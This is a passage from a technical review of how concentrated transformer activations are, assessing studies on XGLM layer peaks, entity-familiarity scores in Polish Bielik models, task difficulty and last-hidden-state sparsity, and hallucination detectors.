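A second measure can show whether the scale of the activations has changed. If the number of activations above a fixed threshold drops but PR does not, all the activations have probably become smaller together. PR and the Gini index are both scale-free, so if PR falls sharply while the Gini index hardly moves, the likely cause is one or two very large coordinates.

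Rotation is another check for the residual stream or an FFN's output, because it preserves a vector's length. If the average absolute activation drops at some layer, and drops by the same proportion after a random rotation of every vector, the vectors have become shorter. If the drop disappears after rotation, the values had become more uneven across the original coordinates. Rotation can't be used to distinguish constant from selective coordinates, because it mixes both with all the others.

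No statistic can correct for recording the wrong activations. A jump at the last layer may appear only because the software returned that layer's output after the final normalisation and the other layers' outputs before normalisation. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one of the 24 maxima was at the final normalisation, in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

#### Neurons respond selectively to the input

If neurons are selective, two texts about the same subject, or two sentences with the same grammar, should share more leading neurons than unrelated texts do. Constant neurons give a large overlap for every pair, and unstructured activations give almost none. The comparison should leave out the first token, since its leading neurons will match across texts anyway.

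Ablation then tests whether the model uses these neurons for the inputs that activate them. The experimenter replaces the leading neurons' activations with their averages and measures how much the prediction loss rises on the inputs where they lead and on other inputs, then repeats the test with an equal number of random neurons as a control. If the leading neurons are selective, the loss should rise mainly on the inputs where they lead. Setting activations to zero is a less specific test because it also removes constant values that the model depends on.

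The tests are most useful in combination:

| Test | Constant neurons | Special tokens | Change of scale | Selective neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the first token | Change remains | Change shrinks or disappears | Change remains | Change remains |
| Delete a fixed set of large neurons | Change disappears | Change often disappears | Change remains | Change mostly remains |
| Compare leading neurons | Same for all inputs | Same for the special tokens | No shift expected | Same for related inputs |
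| Use a scale-free measure | Change remains | Change remains | Change disappears | Change remains |

### The drop near layer 20 in XGLM

Bhattacharya and Bojar found that the flatness of the FFN outputs drops near layer 20 in all four XGLM models. The drop is unlikely to come from a change in overall scale, which flatness ignores, or in the kind of vector measured, which they kept the same within each model. It could still come from how the formula treats signs, and computing PR from the same vectors would show whether it does.

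The position of the drop is harder to explain. The curves line up by layer number, which is unusual for models with such different numbers of layers. Because these are FFN outputs, a layer that adds or removes massive activations should appear as an isolated drop, much like the published one. But in the Llama and Qwen models, such layers are close to the two ends of the network, and layer 20 is not close to either end in any of the four XGLM models. Massive activations could explain the drop only if XGLM behaved quite differently from those families.

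Special tokens can account for only a small drop. Bhattacharya and Bojar removed all punctuation except the mark at the end of each sentence, so the first token and the final full stop are the main candidates. If each word is one token, a sentence of 25 words and a full stop gives 26 prefixes. If the analysis uses only the last token of each prefix, special tokens make up 2 of the 26 vectors, or 7.7 per cent. If it uses every token in every prefix, as one sentence in the paper suggests, they make up 27 of 351, also 7.7 per cent. Even if the flatness of these vectors fell from an ordinary level to zero, the total would fall by only about 8 per cent. The paper plots the scores without listing their values, but any larger drop must involve ordinary words.

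#### What is known about layer 1

The most specific evidence comes from layer 1 of the 2.9B model, where neuron 1849 has the largest activation for every prefix in every language. Its activation seems to be large regardless of the input, like the constant coordinates in ESM3.

However, if Bhattacharya and Bojar took the maximum over all the tokens in a prefix, the first token alone could produce the result. It is part of every prefix, and its vector stays the same as the prefix grows. Although sentences start with different words, massive activations appear in the same coordinates for almost any first token. Neuron 1849 might then be unremarkable for all other tokens. Repeating the analysis without the first token would show whether it explains the result.

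#### What is missing for layer 20

No one has published a similar list of leading neurons for layer 20, and the result for layer 1 can't be used instead, because the two layers are far apart and a coordinate that dominates one FFN's output need not dominate another's. The paper does plot two layers from the middle of the 2.9B model, 21 and 22, and these show some peaks that layer 47 lacks. The peaks suggest that the drop reflects real concentration in that model, but the paper doesn't identify the neurons or give their sizes.

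In the 1.7B and 2.9B models, the distance between the vectors of translated prefixes also reaches its minimum near layer 20. This doesn't establish that neurons there respond to meaning, because a large constant coordinate could produce the same pattern. Such a coordinate cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other, so it adds nothing to the distance between them. If the other coordinates vary little in that layer, the vectors will be both peaked and close together even if they encode no shared meaning.

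A drop in every language doesn't show that the same neurons cause it, either. Flatness doesn't show which neurons are active, so a separate set of language-specific neurons could lower it equally in each language. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* reports such neurons in XGLM, and the sets overlap even less in the larger models, where two languages share at most 60 neurons (1.7B) or 30 (2.9B). The drop for Czech counts against this explanation, but comparing the leading neurons directly would give much stronger evidence.

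The published results leave most of the tests open:

| Test | Layer 1 of the 2.9B model | Near layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Same leading neuron on every input | Yes, neuron 1849 | No published result |
| Size of the leading neuron | No published result | No published result |
| Plot of the activations | One distinct peak | Some peaks in layers 21 and 22 of the 2.9B model |
| Score without the first token | No published result | No published result |
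| Score without the largest coordinates | No published result | No published result |
| Second measure or rotation | No published result | No published result |
| Ablation of the leading neurons | No published result | No published result |

Constant or first-token outliers are the best available explanation for layer 1. For layer 20, the evidence doesn't yet favour either constant or selective neurons. All the missing tests except the ablation can be done with the recorded vectors, without running the models again. The most important test can use an existing method. In their 2023 study of the 1.7B model, Bhattacharya and Bojar sorted the neurons before the FFN's second linear map by their activation for each prefix. Doing the same for the FFN outputs of layers 18 to 22, without the first token, would show whether the leading coordinates stay the same or change with the text.

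## Known and unknown names

Language models often invent details about people and places that were rare or absent in their training data. If recalling a familiar name uses a few specific neurons, while inventing an answer spreads activity over many, then the concentration of FFN activations might reveal an unfamiliar name before the model starts to answer. Brzezinka tested this hypothesis in July 2026 on Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Jin and colleagues claim that unfamiliar inputs instead make activations more concentrated, but their claim is about the residual stream.

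### From a question to two scores

The four Bielik models have 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka collected 42 famous, 42 obscure but real, and 42 invented names in each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). Each name went into a short Polish question meaning "Who is X? Answer in one sentence", with "What is X?" for cities.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record each layer's FFN activations at the last token of the question, before the model generates anything.
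2. Winsorise them at the 99th percentile.
3. Compute the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and Shannon entropy of the energy shares.
4. Compare the scores of two groups of names, and report the layer that separates them best.

The last token comes some way after the name. Measuring at the name gave slightly better separation, but an unusual spelling could directly affect the activations there.

Step 2 limits how concentrated a layer can appear. If the top 1 per cent of neurons all have the same value, the participation ratio can't fall below 1 per cent of the layer's width, or 100 neurons in a layer of 10,000. The scores therefore can't show whether a single neuron dominates.

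It is also unclear which vector the scores describe. The paper refers to activations after SwiGLU, but according to its appendix, the recording code attaches to the activation function. In the usual implementation of these models, that function returns Swish(g), which the FFN then multiplies by the linear value u. If Brzezinka recorded that output, the scores measure how concentrated the gate values are, and the baselines for complete gated activations don't apply.

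### Famous, obscure and invented athletes

The results use AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For athletes, the best layers gave these values:

| Comparison | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented, IPR | 0.936 | 0.984 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Famous and invented, entropy | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
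| Famous and obscure, better measure | 0.989 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| Obscure and invented, better measure | 0.699 | 0.741 | 0.824 | 0.806 |
| Famous and invented, linear probe | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.997 |

With the better measure, AUROC for separating famous athletes from invented ones ranges from 0.946 to 0.984. In the other three domains it ranges from 0.946 to 1.000, and cities are the easiest. Each comparison has only 84 names, so differences of less than about 0.05 between models mean little.

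The linear probe in the last row is a classifier that Brzezinka trained on residual-stream vectors with known labels. It learns a weight for each coordinate, so it can use information about which coordinates are active. IPR and entropy ignore this information, and they need labels only to choose the layer and the measure.

The comparison of famous and obscure athletes is the strongest evidence that the scores reflect familiarity, because all the names are real. The number of tokens in a name doesn't explain the result in the two larger models, where token count alone separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.518, compared with at least 0.971 for the concentration scores.

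Obscure and invented names should be hard to tell apart if the scores reflect only familiarity and the models know neither group. The AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82 suggests that the spelling of the invented names also matters, or that the models have some familiarity with the obscure ones. Brzezinka treats these values as an upper limit on the effect of spelling. But AUROC values aren't additive, so they can't be used to calculate how much of the separation between famous and invented names comes from spelling.

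Brzezinka repeated the experiment with two Gemma 4 models, which are less focused on Polish. The average AUROC for separating famous from invented names was 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger one. It was lowest for athletes and musicians, whose fame is often confined to Poland, as expected if the scores depend on what was in a model's training data.

### Could the best layer be a lucky one?

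With dozens of layers and two measures to choose from, the best AUROC can be well above 0.5 by chance. To find out how far above, Brzezinka shuffled the names' labels 10,000 times and chose the best layer and measure again after each shuffle. The best AUROC after shuffling averaged about 0.65, with a 95th percentile between 0.701 and 0.715 depending on the model, and no shuffle matched the real results.

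A second check used half the names to choose the layer and the measure, and the other half to compute AUROC. The average AUROC over 200 random splits was 0.93 to 0.97, so choosing a layer and a measure that happened to score well by chance can't explain the main result.

Even so, some layers separate the names well, while adjacent ones hardly separate them at all. Brzezinka looked for a range of relative depths at which AUROC stayed within 90 per cent of its maximum in all four models. Entropy had such a range, from 48 to 77 per cent of the way through the network, but IPR had none. The linear probe works well from about 20 per cent of the way through every model onwards. Information about familiarity is therefore present in the residual stream at most depths, but it affects FFN concentration only in some layers.

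The choice of measure also matters. In the 11B model, with the layer chosen on half the names, IPR had an average AUROC of 0.972 on the other half, while entropy had 0.836. Effective rank, computed from the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens in the question, was less reliable. Its best AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.94 across the four models.

### Moving the winsorising threshold

The two checks repeated the choice of layer and measure but kept the winsorising threshold at the 99th percentile. Brzezinka tested other thresholds only in the 1.5B model, with an earlier list of athletes:

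| Threshold | Best layer, IPR | Best layer, entropy | Layer 22, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.899 | 0.910 | 0.509 |
| 99th percentile | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.836 | 0.890 | 0.782 |
| No winsorising | 0.889 | 0.905 | 0.731 |

The published threshold gives the highest AUROC for both measures. At every threshold, some layer separates the known names from the unknown ones, but it isn't always the same layer. For example, layer 22 has the best entropy result at the 99th percentile but is no better than chance at the 95th.

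At layer 22, AUROC drops when the threshold is lowered to the 95th percentile, which makes the top 5 per cent of neurons equal and leaves the rest unchanged. The difference between famous and invented names must therefore depend on how far those top neurons rise above the others. The largest 1 per cent seem to obscure this difference, since AUROC is also lower when their values are left unchanged. The effect doesn't seem to come from one or two huge activations, but it could still involve a few hundred neurons, and the scores don't identify them.

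### Which names are more concentrated?

Brzezinka reports every AUROC as the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC. A score of 0.95 could therefore mean that famous names have the higher IPR in 95 per cent of pairs or in only 5 per cent. The published scores show that the groups differ, but not which is more concentrated.

The paper's discussion associates spread-out activity with missing knowledge, and recommends sending questions with high dispersion to a search system or declining to answer them. This agrees with the original hypothesis, but the paper doesn't report average IPR or entropy for famous and invented names, so it remains unconfirmed that invented names produce more spread-out activity. The direction of the difference could also vary between layers, and even at layer 22 it could be opposite for the results with winsorising (0.944) and without it (0.731). The published code saves the scores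 for each layer, so comparing the group averages would show which group has more spread-out activity.

If activations were more concentrated for famous names, the cause could be a set of neurons that respond to any familiar name rather than separate neurons for each name. There is some evidence of a general signal in the residual stream, where probes trained on one group of people, such as athletes, distinguished famous from invented names in another group with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.998. To test whether FFN neurons behave in the same way, an experimenter could compare the most active neurons for different famous names, after excluding neurons that are equally active for invented names.

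### Familiar names and false answers

A model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete and used another language model to check them. By the strictest standard, the 1.5B model gave correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19. Yet the concentration scores separated famous from invented athletes almost equally well in all four models.

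The scores did not reliably separate correct from false answers about famous athletes. Brzezinka applied three standards of correctness to each of the four models, and eight of the twelve combinations left at least eight athletes in each group. The best AUROC in each of those combinations was between 0.68 and 0.78. Chance selection alone had reached about 0.70 with twice as many names, and some of the best layers were at the start of the network, which is another sign of noise.

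Checking a model's answers for consistency works better for this purpose. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, separated correct from false answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. This test included all 126 athletes, so it was easier than the test on famous athletes alone. Semantic entropy separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.83, and it required generating five answers.

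The Bielik models almost never used any information they had about a name's familiarity to decline a question. Their 2,520 answers about athletes, 840 of them about invented people, included two refusals and one hedged answer. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but the larger Gemma model received the same instruction and refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes.

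### A harder test with 1,440 names

Famous and invented names are an easy contrast. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, replaced them with 1,200 real Polish names, spread evenly over ten levels of popularity on Wikipedia, and 240 invented names with similar token counts. On a subset of 320 names, the concentration scores did much worse than before:

| Model | Concentration score | Linear probe |
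|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.746 | 0.934 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.707 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.666 | 0.859 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.657 | 0.871 |

A classifier that used only the letters in each name reached 0.786, higher than the concentration score reached in any of the four models. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples, but spelling alone can still account for a score of this size. The probe scored higher than the letter classifier, which is better evidence that the models represent familiarity itself.

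The concentration scores also rose modestly with popularity among the real names. Their average rank correlation with Wikipedia page views was 0.37 to 0.43 in four Bielik models and 0.04 to 0.16 in three Qwen3 models. In PLLuM 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 with further training on Polish text, the correlation was 0.28, which is 0.22 higher than in Llama 3.1 itself. This suggests that exposure to Polish names contributes to the effect. The correlations are slightly inflated, because Brzezinka chose each layer for its ability to separate the most popular names from invented ones.

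This study doesn't establish the direction of the effect either, because it reverses scores where necessary so that a higher value always means a more familiar name.

Brzezinka also tested whether a familiarity signal affects refusals in the 12B Gemma model. The signal was a direction in the residual stream, calculated as the difference between the average vectors for famous and unfamiliar athletes. Pushing the vectors towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Pushing them the other way reduced refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model invented biographies instead. The experiment supports a causal role for this direction, but it didn't vary FFN concentration independently.

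### Prompts that announce an expert

Researchers have also tested whether concentration predicts how certain a model's output is. Zhang and colleagues examined the belief that telling a model the kind of task makes its computation sparser and its answers more stable. They used about 200 prompts in each of three areas (mathematics, formatting and common sense). They ran each prompt alone and with each of four kinds of prefix, including an expert instruction such as "You are a Math Expert", a tag naming the correct area, and a meaningless tag.

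Expert instructions and correct tags both produced the slight drop in the Hoyer measure described earlier. Zhang and colleagues correlated each prompt's change in the Hoyer measure with its changes in output entropy (how uncertain the model is about each next token) and variation in meaning (how much five sampled answers differ).

| Model | Expert instruction, output entropy | Correct tag, output entropy | Expert instruction, variation in meaning |
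|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.309 | 0.204 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.043 | 0.142 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.013 | 0.067 |

The positive correlations mean that the output tended to be more certain when activations were more spread out, contrary to the belief being tested. But the relationship is weak, as even the highest correlation accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in output entropy.

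The main text describes the link as present only in Qwen, with correlations near zero in the other models, but the detailed results are less clear-cut. For expert instructions, the correlations with output entropy in Mistral and Llama are small but statistically significant. For variation in meaning, Qwen is the only model without a significant correlation.

Longer prompts could partly explain the lower Hoyer measure. The study averages the measure over all prompt tokens, and the first token can have massive activations. If the first token has a Hoyer measure of 0.95 and every other token has 0.25, adding 14 ordinary tokens to a 30-token prompt lowers the average by 0.007 without changing any token's activations. That is about the size of the reported changes. Adding 14 tokens to a 100-token prompt lowers the average by less than 0.001. Zhang and colleagues report that meaningless tags had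 almost no effect, which counts against this explanation for the short tags. The expert instructions are longer, so it would be useful to recalculate the averages without the first token.

### Kurtosis in a hallucination detector

Kurtosis can also be one input to a trained detector of false answers. In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) gave two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Llama 2, questions paired with correct or false answers. For each of 32 layers, they summarised the residual stream with statistics including its length, mean, sparsity and kurtosis. They then trained a neural network and an ensemble of other classifiers on these statistics to predict which answers were false.

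Because the detector receives the answer as well as the question, it has more information than the Bielik scores, which come from the question alone. It also needs labelled examples. Its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 in English, but performance was lower in languages that the underlying models handle less well:

| Language | AUROC across two models and two datasets |
|---|---|
| English | 0.983–0.986 |
| French | 0.949–0.962 |
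| Bangla | 0.863–0.891 |
| Amharic | 0.734–0.785 |

The contribution of kurtosis is unknown. Alvi and colleagues tested the detector without some of its main components, and AUROC fell by about 0.05 to 0.11. They did not remove kurtosis or any other single statistic, so the detector might work equally well without kurtosis.

On TriviaQA, one of the two datasets, the detector could also have learned to recognise differences in style or length between correct and false answers. The correct answers to these general-knowledge questions came from the original dataset, while a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote the false ones. Using correct and false answers written by the same model would remove much of this difference, and repeating the test without kurtosis would show whether measuring concentration improves detection.

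## Easy and hard tasks

Jin and colleagues claim that the harder a task is for a language model, the more concentrated its final representation becomes. Brzezinka tested the opposite hypothesis for unfamiliar material, using names.

The vector is the last hidden state, meaning the residual stream at the final layer and the last token of the prompt. The model uses it to predict the first token of its answer. The main measure is top-k energy, and the others are the Hoyer measure and an entropy-based "effective rank". The models answered without first reasoning step by step, because the pattern was less stable when they did.

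### Four kinds of difficulty

Difficulty has no single definition, so Jin and colleagues varied it in four ways:

| Kind of difficulty | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Basic problems | Competition problems |
| Answer options | 10 options | 15 or 20 options |
| Conflicting context | A true statement | The same statement with an error |
| Context length | About 8,000 tokens | Up to about 64,000 tokens |

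Concentration was higher for the harder version in all four cases. The main results come from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The appendices show a difference in the same direction for other Qwen and Llama models, including ones with about 70 billion parameters.

The mathematics problems come from MATH-500, which has 500 problems in five levels, and DeepMath-103K, which gives each problem a difficulty score from about 1 to 10. For the second test, the researchers added wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in 14 academic subjects, for example by changing the sign of an existing option. Average concentration rose with each addition in nearly every subject.

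The third test used pairs of true and false statements. In one pair, the true version says that an equation shows the equality of two expressions, and the false version says nine. For Qwen2.5-3B, the paper lists increases of 0.038, 0.011 and 0.010 for the false versions, apparently in top-5% energy, top-10% energy and the Hoyer measure, respectively. The fourth test kept the question the same but lengthened the background text before it.

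A smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B put different contexts before simple questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside:

| Context | Example | Top-5% energy | Top-10% energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | Bananas are white inside | 57.2% | 67.2% |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa | 58.2% | 67.7% |
| False | Bananas are green inside | 59.8% | 69.4% |
| Random word | "Promotion" | 76.0% | 82.0% |

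The random word has by far the largest effect, although it hardly makes the question harder. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a response to text unlike the training data. This differs from the claim that "harder is sparser", because a prompt can be unusual without being hard, or the reverse.

### Strong averages and weak correlations

On MATH-500, the correlation between difficulty level and each of three measures was above 0.89 in magnitude. Each correlation was calculated from five points, the average for each difficulty level. With five points, a correlation must reach 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so these results only just qualify. The three measures also describe the same vectors, so their agreement adds little evidence.

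DeepMath gives a better idea of the size of the effect, because each problem counts separately. Jin and colleagues sampled 10,000 problems and report these correlations with difficulty:

| Model and layer | Top-5% energy | Top-10% energy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, final layer | 0.129 | 0.130 | −0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, final layer | 0.271 | 0.271 | −0.135 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.072 | −0.089 | 0.052 |

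Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Difficulty accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in top-5% energy in the 1.5B model and less than 2 per cent in the 3B model.

For the 7B model, the text gives p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁹ instead of coefficients. With 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a p-value, but it would account for only 5 per cent of the variation. The relationship is very unlikely to be chance, but the p-values make it look much stronger than it is.

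The weak and strong correlations are compatible because averaging removes most of the variation within each level. For example, if the correlation across individual problems is 0.23 and each of five levels has 100 problems, the expected correlation between level and average concentration is about 0.92. The same applies to the correlation of −0.915 between accuracy on MATH-500 and top-10% energy across levels. Neither figure means that concentration can identify which individual problems a model will get wrong.

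### An effect at the end of the network

The pattern depends on the layer. In the context-length test, the measures hardly differed between short and long contexts in the middle layers but diverged near the output. On DeepMath, the correlations at layer 8 of the 1.5B model were weak and had the opposite sign, so activations were slightly less concentrated on harder problems. Jin and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to the final stage of processing.

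At that stage, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the vector's concentration may depend on which token the model is about to produce. For the conflicting statements, the model is prompted to answer "True" or "False". The correct answer is "True" for the original statements and "False" for the altered ones, and the vectors for those two words could differ in concentration regardless of difficulty. Adding answer options creates a similar problem because it gives the model more letters to choose from.

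The experiment with bananas and mangoes avoids the true-or-false problem because the model completes a sentence. Top-5% energy was still 2.6 percentage points higher with the false context than with the related one. This supports the idea that conflicting information raises top-5% energy, though the table gives only averages for one small model. A more general control would be to compare easy and hard prompts for which the model predicts the same next token.

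Familiarity can also affect how certain the model is about the first token of its answer. In the Bielik models, Brzezinka found that the entropy of this token separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83. A study of the final layer therefore needs to separate how concentrated the activation vector is from how certain the resulting prediction is.

### Prompt length and outlier dimensions

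The appendices cover other models, separate results for each academic subject, different types of context and the comparison with layer 8. They don't include a control for prompt length or outlier dimensions.

Prompt length could affect the results of three of the four tests. Adding options lengthens the prompt, the context test varies length directly, and hard mathematics problems may take more words to state. In the fourth test, the conflicting statements, each pair differs by only a word or so. The random-word result also counts against a simple effect of length, since "Promotion" gives the shortest prompt of the four and the highest concentration. Length could still contribute to the other results, and comparing easy and hard DeepMath problems with equal token counts would show how much.

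Outlier dimensions could have a larger influence. Suppose a handful of coordinates hold a share f of the energy and the rest are Gaussian. The two measures would then be approximately

top-5% energy = f + 0.28 × (1 − f)

top-10% energy = f + 0.44 × (1 − f)

For the related context, both measured values give an f of about 0.41. For the random word, they give 0.67 and 0.68. Both rows of the table would therefore fit if a few large coordinates held about two fifths of the energy for the related context and two thirds for the random word. Other distributions might fit too, but the agreement makes this explanation worth testing.

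If this explanation is correct, the random word changed the balance between a few dominant coordinates and all the others, rather than making the model use a smaller set of specialised coordinates. Deleting a fixed set of outlier dimensions, chosen on other prompts, and recomputing top-k energy would distinguish the two possibilities.

### Training on an invented world

To find out where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained models from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph. Each training example is a fact such as "Q12 P3 Q45", meaning that entity 12 has relation 3 to entity 45. Rules connect the facts. For example, if x has relation 1 to y, and y has relation 2 to z, then x has relation 3 to z.

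The models learned only to predict the next character. The researchers then tested them on three sets of facts:

- The easy set contains facts from the training data.
- The medium set contains unseen facts that follow from rules with at least three steps.
- The hard set contains unseen facts that follow from rules with one or two steps.

Short rules are harder here because more facts satisfy them, so a question often has several valid answers. The hard set is therefore both more ambiguous and less familiar, and either property could affect the last hidden state.

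The largest model has 1.34 billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates. Its top-5% energy rose from about 27.5 to 31.8 per cent early in training, then fell back to 27.8 per cent while accuracy held steady. Top-5% energy rose and fell similarly in a smaller model with 16 layers. Jin and colleagues report that harder facts produced more concentrated vectors only in models with enough capacity and training.

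They describe two phases. In the first, feature selection, the model discards irrelevant features and relies on a few useful ones. In the second, feature consolidation, it spreads the information over more coordinates, which they suggest makes the representation more robust. Representations of unfamiliar inputs remain more concentrated because the model has not consolidated them.

The paper does not compare these values with a Gaussian baseline. For a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, the formula derived earlier gives a top-5% energy of 27.9 per cent, which is almost exactly the model's value at the start and end. In between, top-5% energy rises above this baseline and then falls back to it. The fall is compatible with information spread over many coordinates, but top-5% energy cannot distinguish such a representation from random numbers.

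The average absolute activation, summed over the 2,048 coordinates, followed the same course, falling to 1,587 and then recovering to 1,619. For Gaussian numbers with an average square of 1, the sum would be 1,634. The values are close to this, so the researchers probably recorded the vectors after the model's final normalisation, which sets the average square to 1 before applying a learned scale to each coordinate.

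Familiar and unfamiliar facts differed by about half a percentage point in top-5% energy. A single vector of 2,048 independent Gaussian numbers varies by a little under one point by chance, so the difference could be reliable over many facts but would be almost useless for judging a single one. It is also far smaller than the differences between contexts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where top-5% energy was at least 57 per cent. The small model therefore shows a difference in the same direction as Qwen2.5-1.5B, but not its high concentration.

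### What the proof assumes

Jin and colleagues support the two phases with a mathematical argument. It concerns N, the average absolute activation over all coordinates and training examples, which changes at the rate

dN/dt = −D − C + R

D comes from the gradient of the prediction loss, C comes from weight decay, and R covers the remaining influences. Weight decay steadily shrinks a network's weights during training. In this simplified model, it also shrinks the activations, so C is roughly λN, where λ is the strength of the decay.

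For the first phase, the proof assumes that the combined size of D and R is at most B. When N is larger than about B/λ, weight decay then outweighs them and N must fall.

For the second phase, it assumes that some training examples remain hard. The gradient for each hard example must make that example's active coordinates larger and interact only weakly with the gradients for other examples. If this effect is strong enough and N is small enough, −D outweighs weight decay and N rises for a limited time.

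The theorem gives separate conditions for the fall and the rise, but as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't prove that one training run will go through both. It also fits the experiment poorly, because the models were trained without weight decay, according to the appendix. This means λ is zero and the threshold B/λ is infinite, so the first part of the proof no longer predicts any fall.

N can also change without a change in concentration because N, unlike top-5% energy, depends on the scale of the activations. The final normalisation would cancel any uniform reduction. Explaining the observed rise in top-5% energy therefore requires showing why some coordinates shrink more than others.

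The second part doesn't establish the link with familiarity. In the proof, growth comes from training examples that the model still gets wrong, but the proposed explanation is that activations for an example become less concentrated once the model has mastered it. The theorem averages over the whole training set and doesn't compare familiar with unfamiliar inputs.

### Learning can raise or lower sparseness

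An older neuroscience result gives reason for caution about inferring a purpose from such a curve. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) asked in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* whether the falling sparseness that Berkes and colleagues found in young ferrets ruled out sparse coding, the theory that the visual cortex represents images with as little activity as possible.

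They simulated a network called SAILnet, in which 250 neurons learn to represent small patches of photographs. The neurons inhibit one another, and each adjusts its firing threshold to maintain a target average rate. The researchers ran the same network from two starting points:

| Starting point | Change in sparseness during learning |
|---|---|
| High thresholds, strong inhibition | Falls |
| Low thresholds, weak inhibition | Rises |

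The direction was the same for all three measures: the share of inactive neurons, population sparseness and lifetime sparseness. Both networks ended with similar sparseness, and the features they learned matched recordings from macaque visual cortex equally well. In SparseNet, an older sparse-coding model, sparseness likewise rose or fell depending only on the size of the initial weights.

Zylberberg and DeWeese conclude that the trend in sparseness during learning reveals little about what a network is optimising. The network's settings determine the sparseness it eventually reaches, and the starting point determines whether it approaches that level from above or below. In SAILnet, sparseness could also drop below its final value before recovering, and the size of the drop depended on the starting point and the learning rate.

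The rise and fall in the language model could be an overshoot in the other direction. SAILnet has a mechanism that pulls firing rates towards a target, and a transformer does not, so the comparison is only suggestive. Jin and colleagues also used a learning rate that increased over the first fifth of training and then declined, which could affect when concentration peaks. Repeating the training with different initial weights and a constant learning rate would show whether the two phases are a general feature of learning or a result of these settings.

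### Choosing worked examples

Jin and colleagues also use the measure to choose worked examples for prompts. Including a few such examples often helps a model solve problems better. Their method, Sparsity-Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning, estimates difficulty from the concentration of the last hidden state and selects examples that match the difficulty of the new problem.

On MATH-500, accuracy was 76.6 per cent with this method and 75.2 per cent without it, a difference of 7 problems out of 500. The standard error of each accuracy is about 1.9 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance if the two results are treated as independent.

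Both methods were tested on the same problems, which allows a more sensitive comparison, but a net gain of 7 would still be statistically significant only if the methods gave different outcomes on no more than 9 problems, such as 8 improvements and 1 new error. Using different worked examples could easily change more outcomes than that. A modest benefit is possible, but this test is too small to establish it. The test also would not show that concentration is a better guide than a simpler one, such as problem length.

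### Fewer neurons for predictable text

Other studies seem to contradict the claim that easy inputs have spread-out representations. In the sparse models of Cetin and colleagues, tokens followed by predictable text activated the fewest FFN neurons.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with a different, brain-inspired architecture. The input was a repeating pattern of a fixed 13-letter sequence followed by eight repetitions of a random eight-letter word. In the model's second layer, 4.0 to 7.5 per cent of neurons were active while it was memorising the word, but only about 2.5 per cent were active during the repetitions. The difference was largest in the slowest-responding half of the neurons.

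These studies differ in almost every aspect of the measurement:

| Study | Vector | Layer | Token | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Residual stream | Final | Last in the prompt | More concentrated for harder tasks |
| Cetin and colleagues | FFN activations | Average of all layers | Every token | Fewer active neurons before predictable text |
| *The Dragon Hatchling* | Neurons in another architecture | Second | Every letter | Fewer active neurons for repeated text |
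| Brzezinka | FFN gate values or activations | Best layer, often in the middle | Last in the question | Familiar and unfamiliar names differ, direction not reported |

The choice of vector alone can reverse the result. The number of active neurons doesn't determine how concentrated the sum of their output vectors is. Consider four neurons with these output vectors:

| Neuron | Output vector |
|---|---|
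| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| 3 | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| 4 | (1, −1, −1, 1) |

If only neuron 1 is active, the activations have a participation ratio of 1, but the output is spread evenly across all four dimensions and has a participation ratio of 4. If all four neurons are equally active, the activations have a participation ratio of 4, but the outputs add up to (4, 0, 0, 0), which has a participation ratio of 1. An easy input could therefore activate few neurons and still produce a spread-out residual stream.

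The studies also compare different things. Jin and colleagues keep the end of the prompt the same within each test and change what comes before it. Cetin and colleagues compare different tokens, such as "doi" and "Vermont", so their result partly reflects which token it is. The next token can also be easy to predict when the task is hard. For example, the token after "doesn" is predictable in almost any text, including a difficult mathematics problem.

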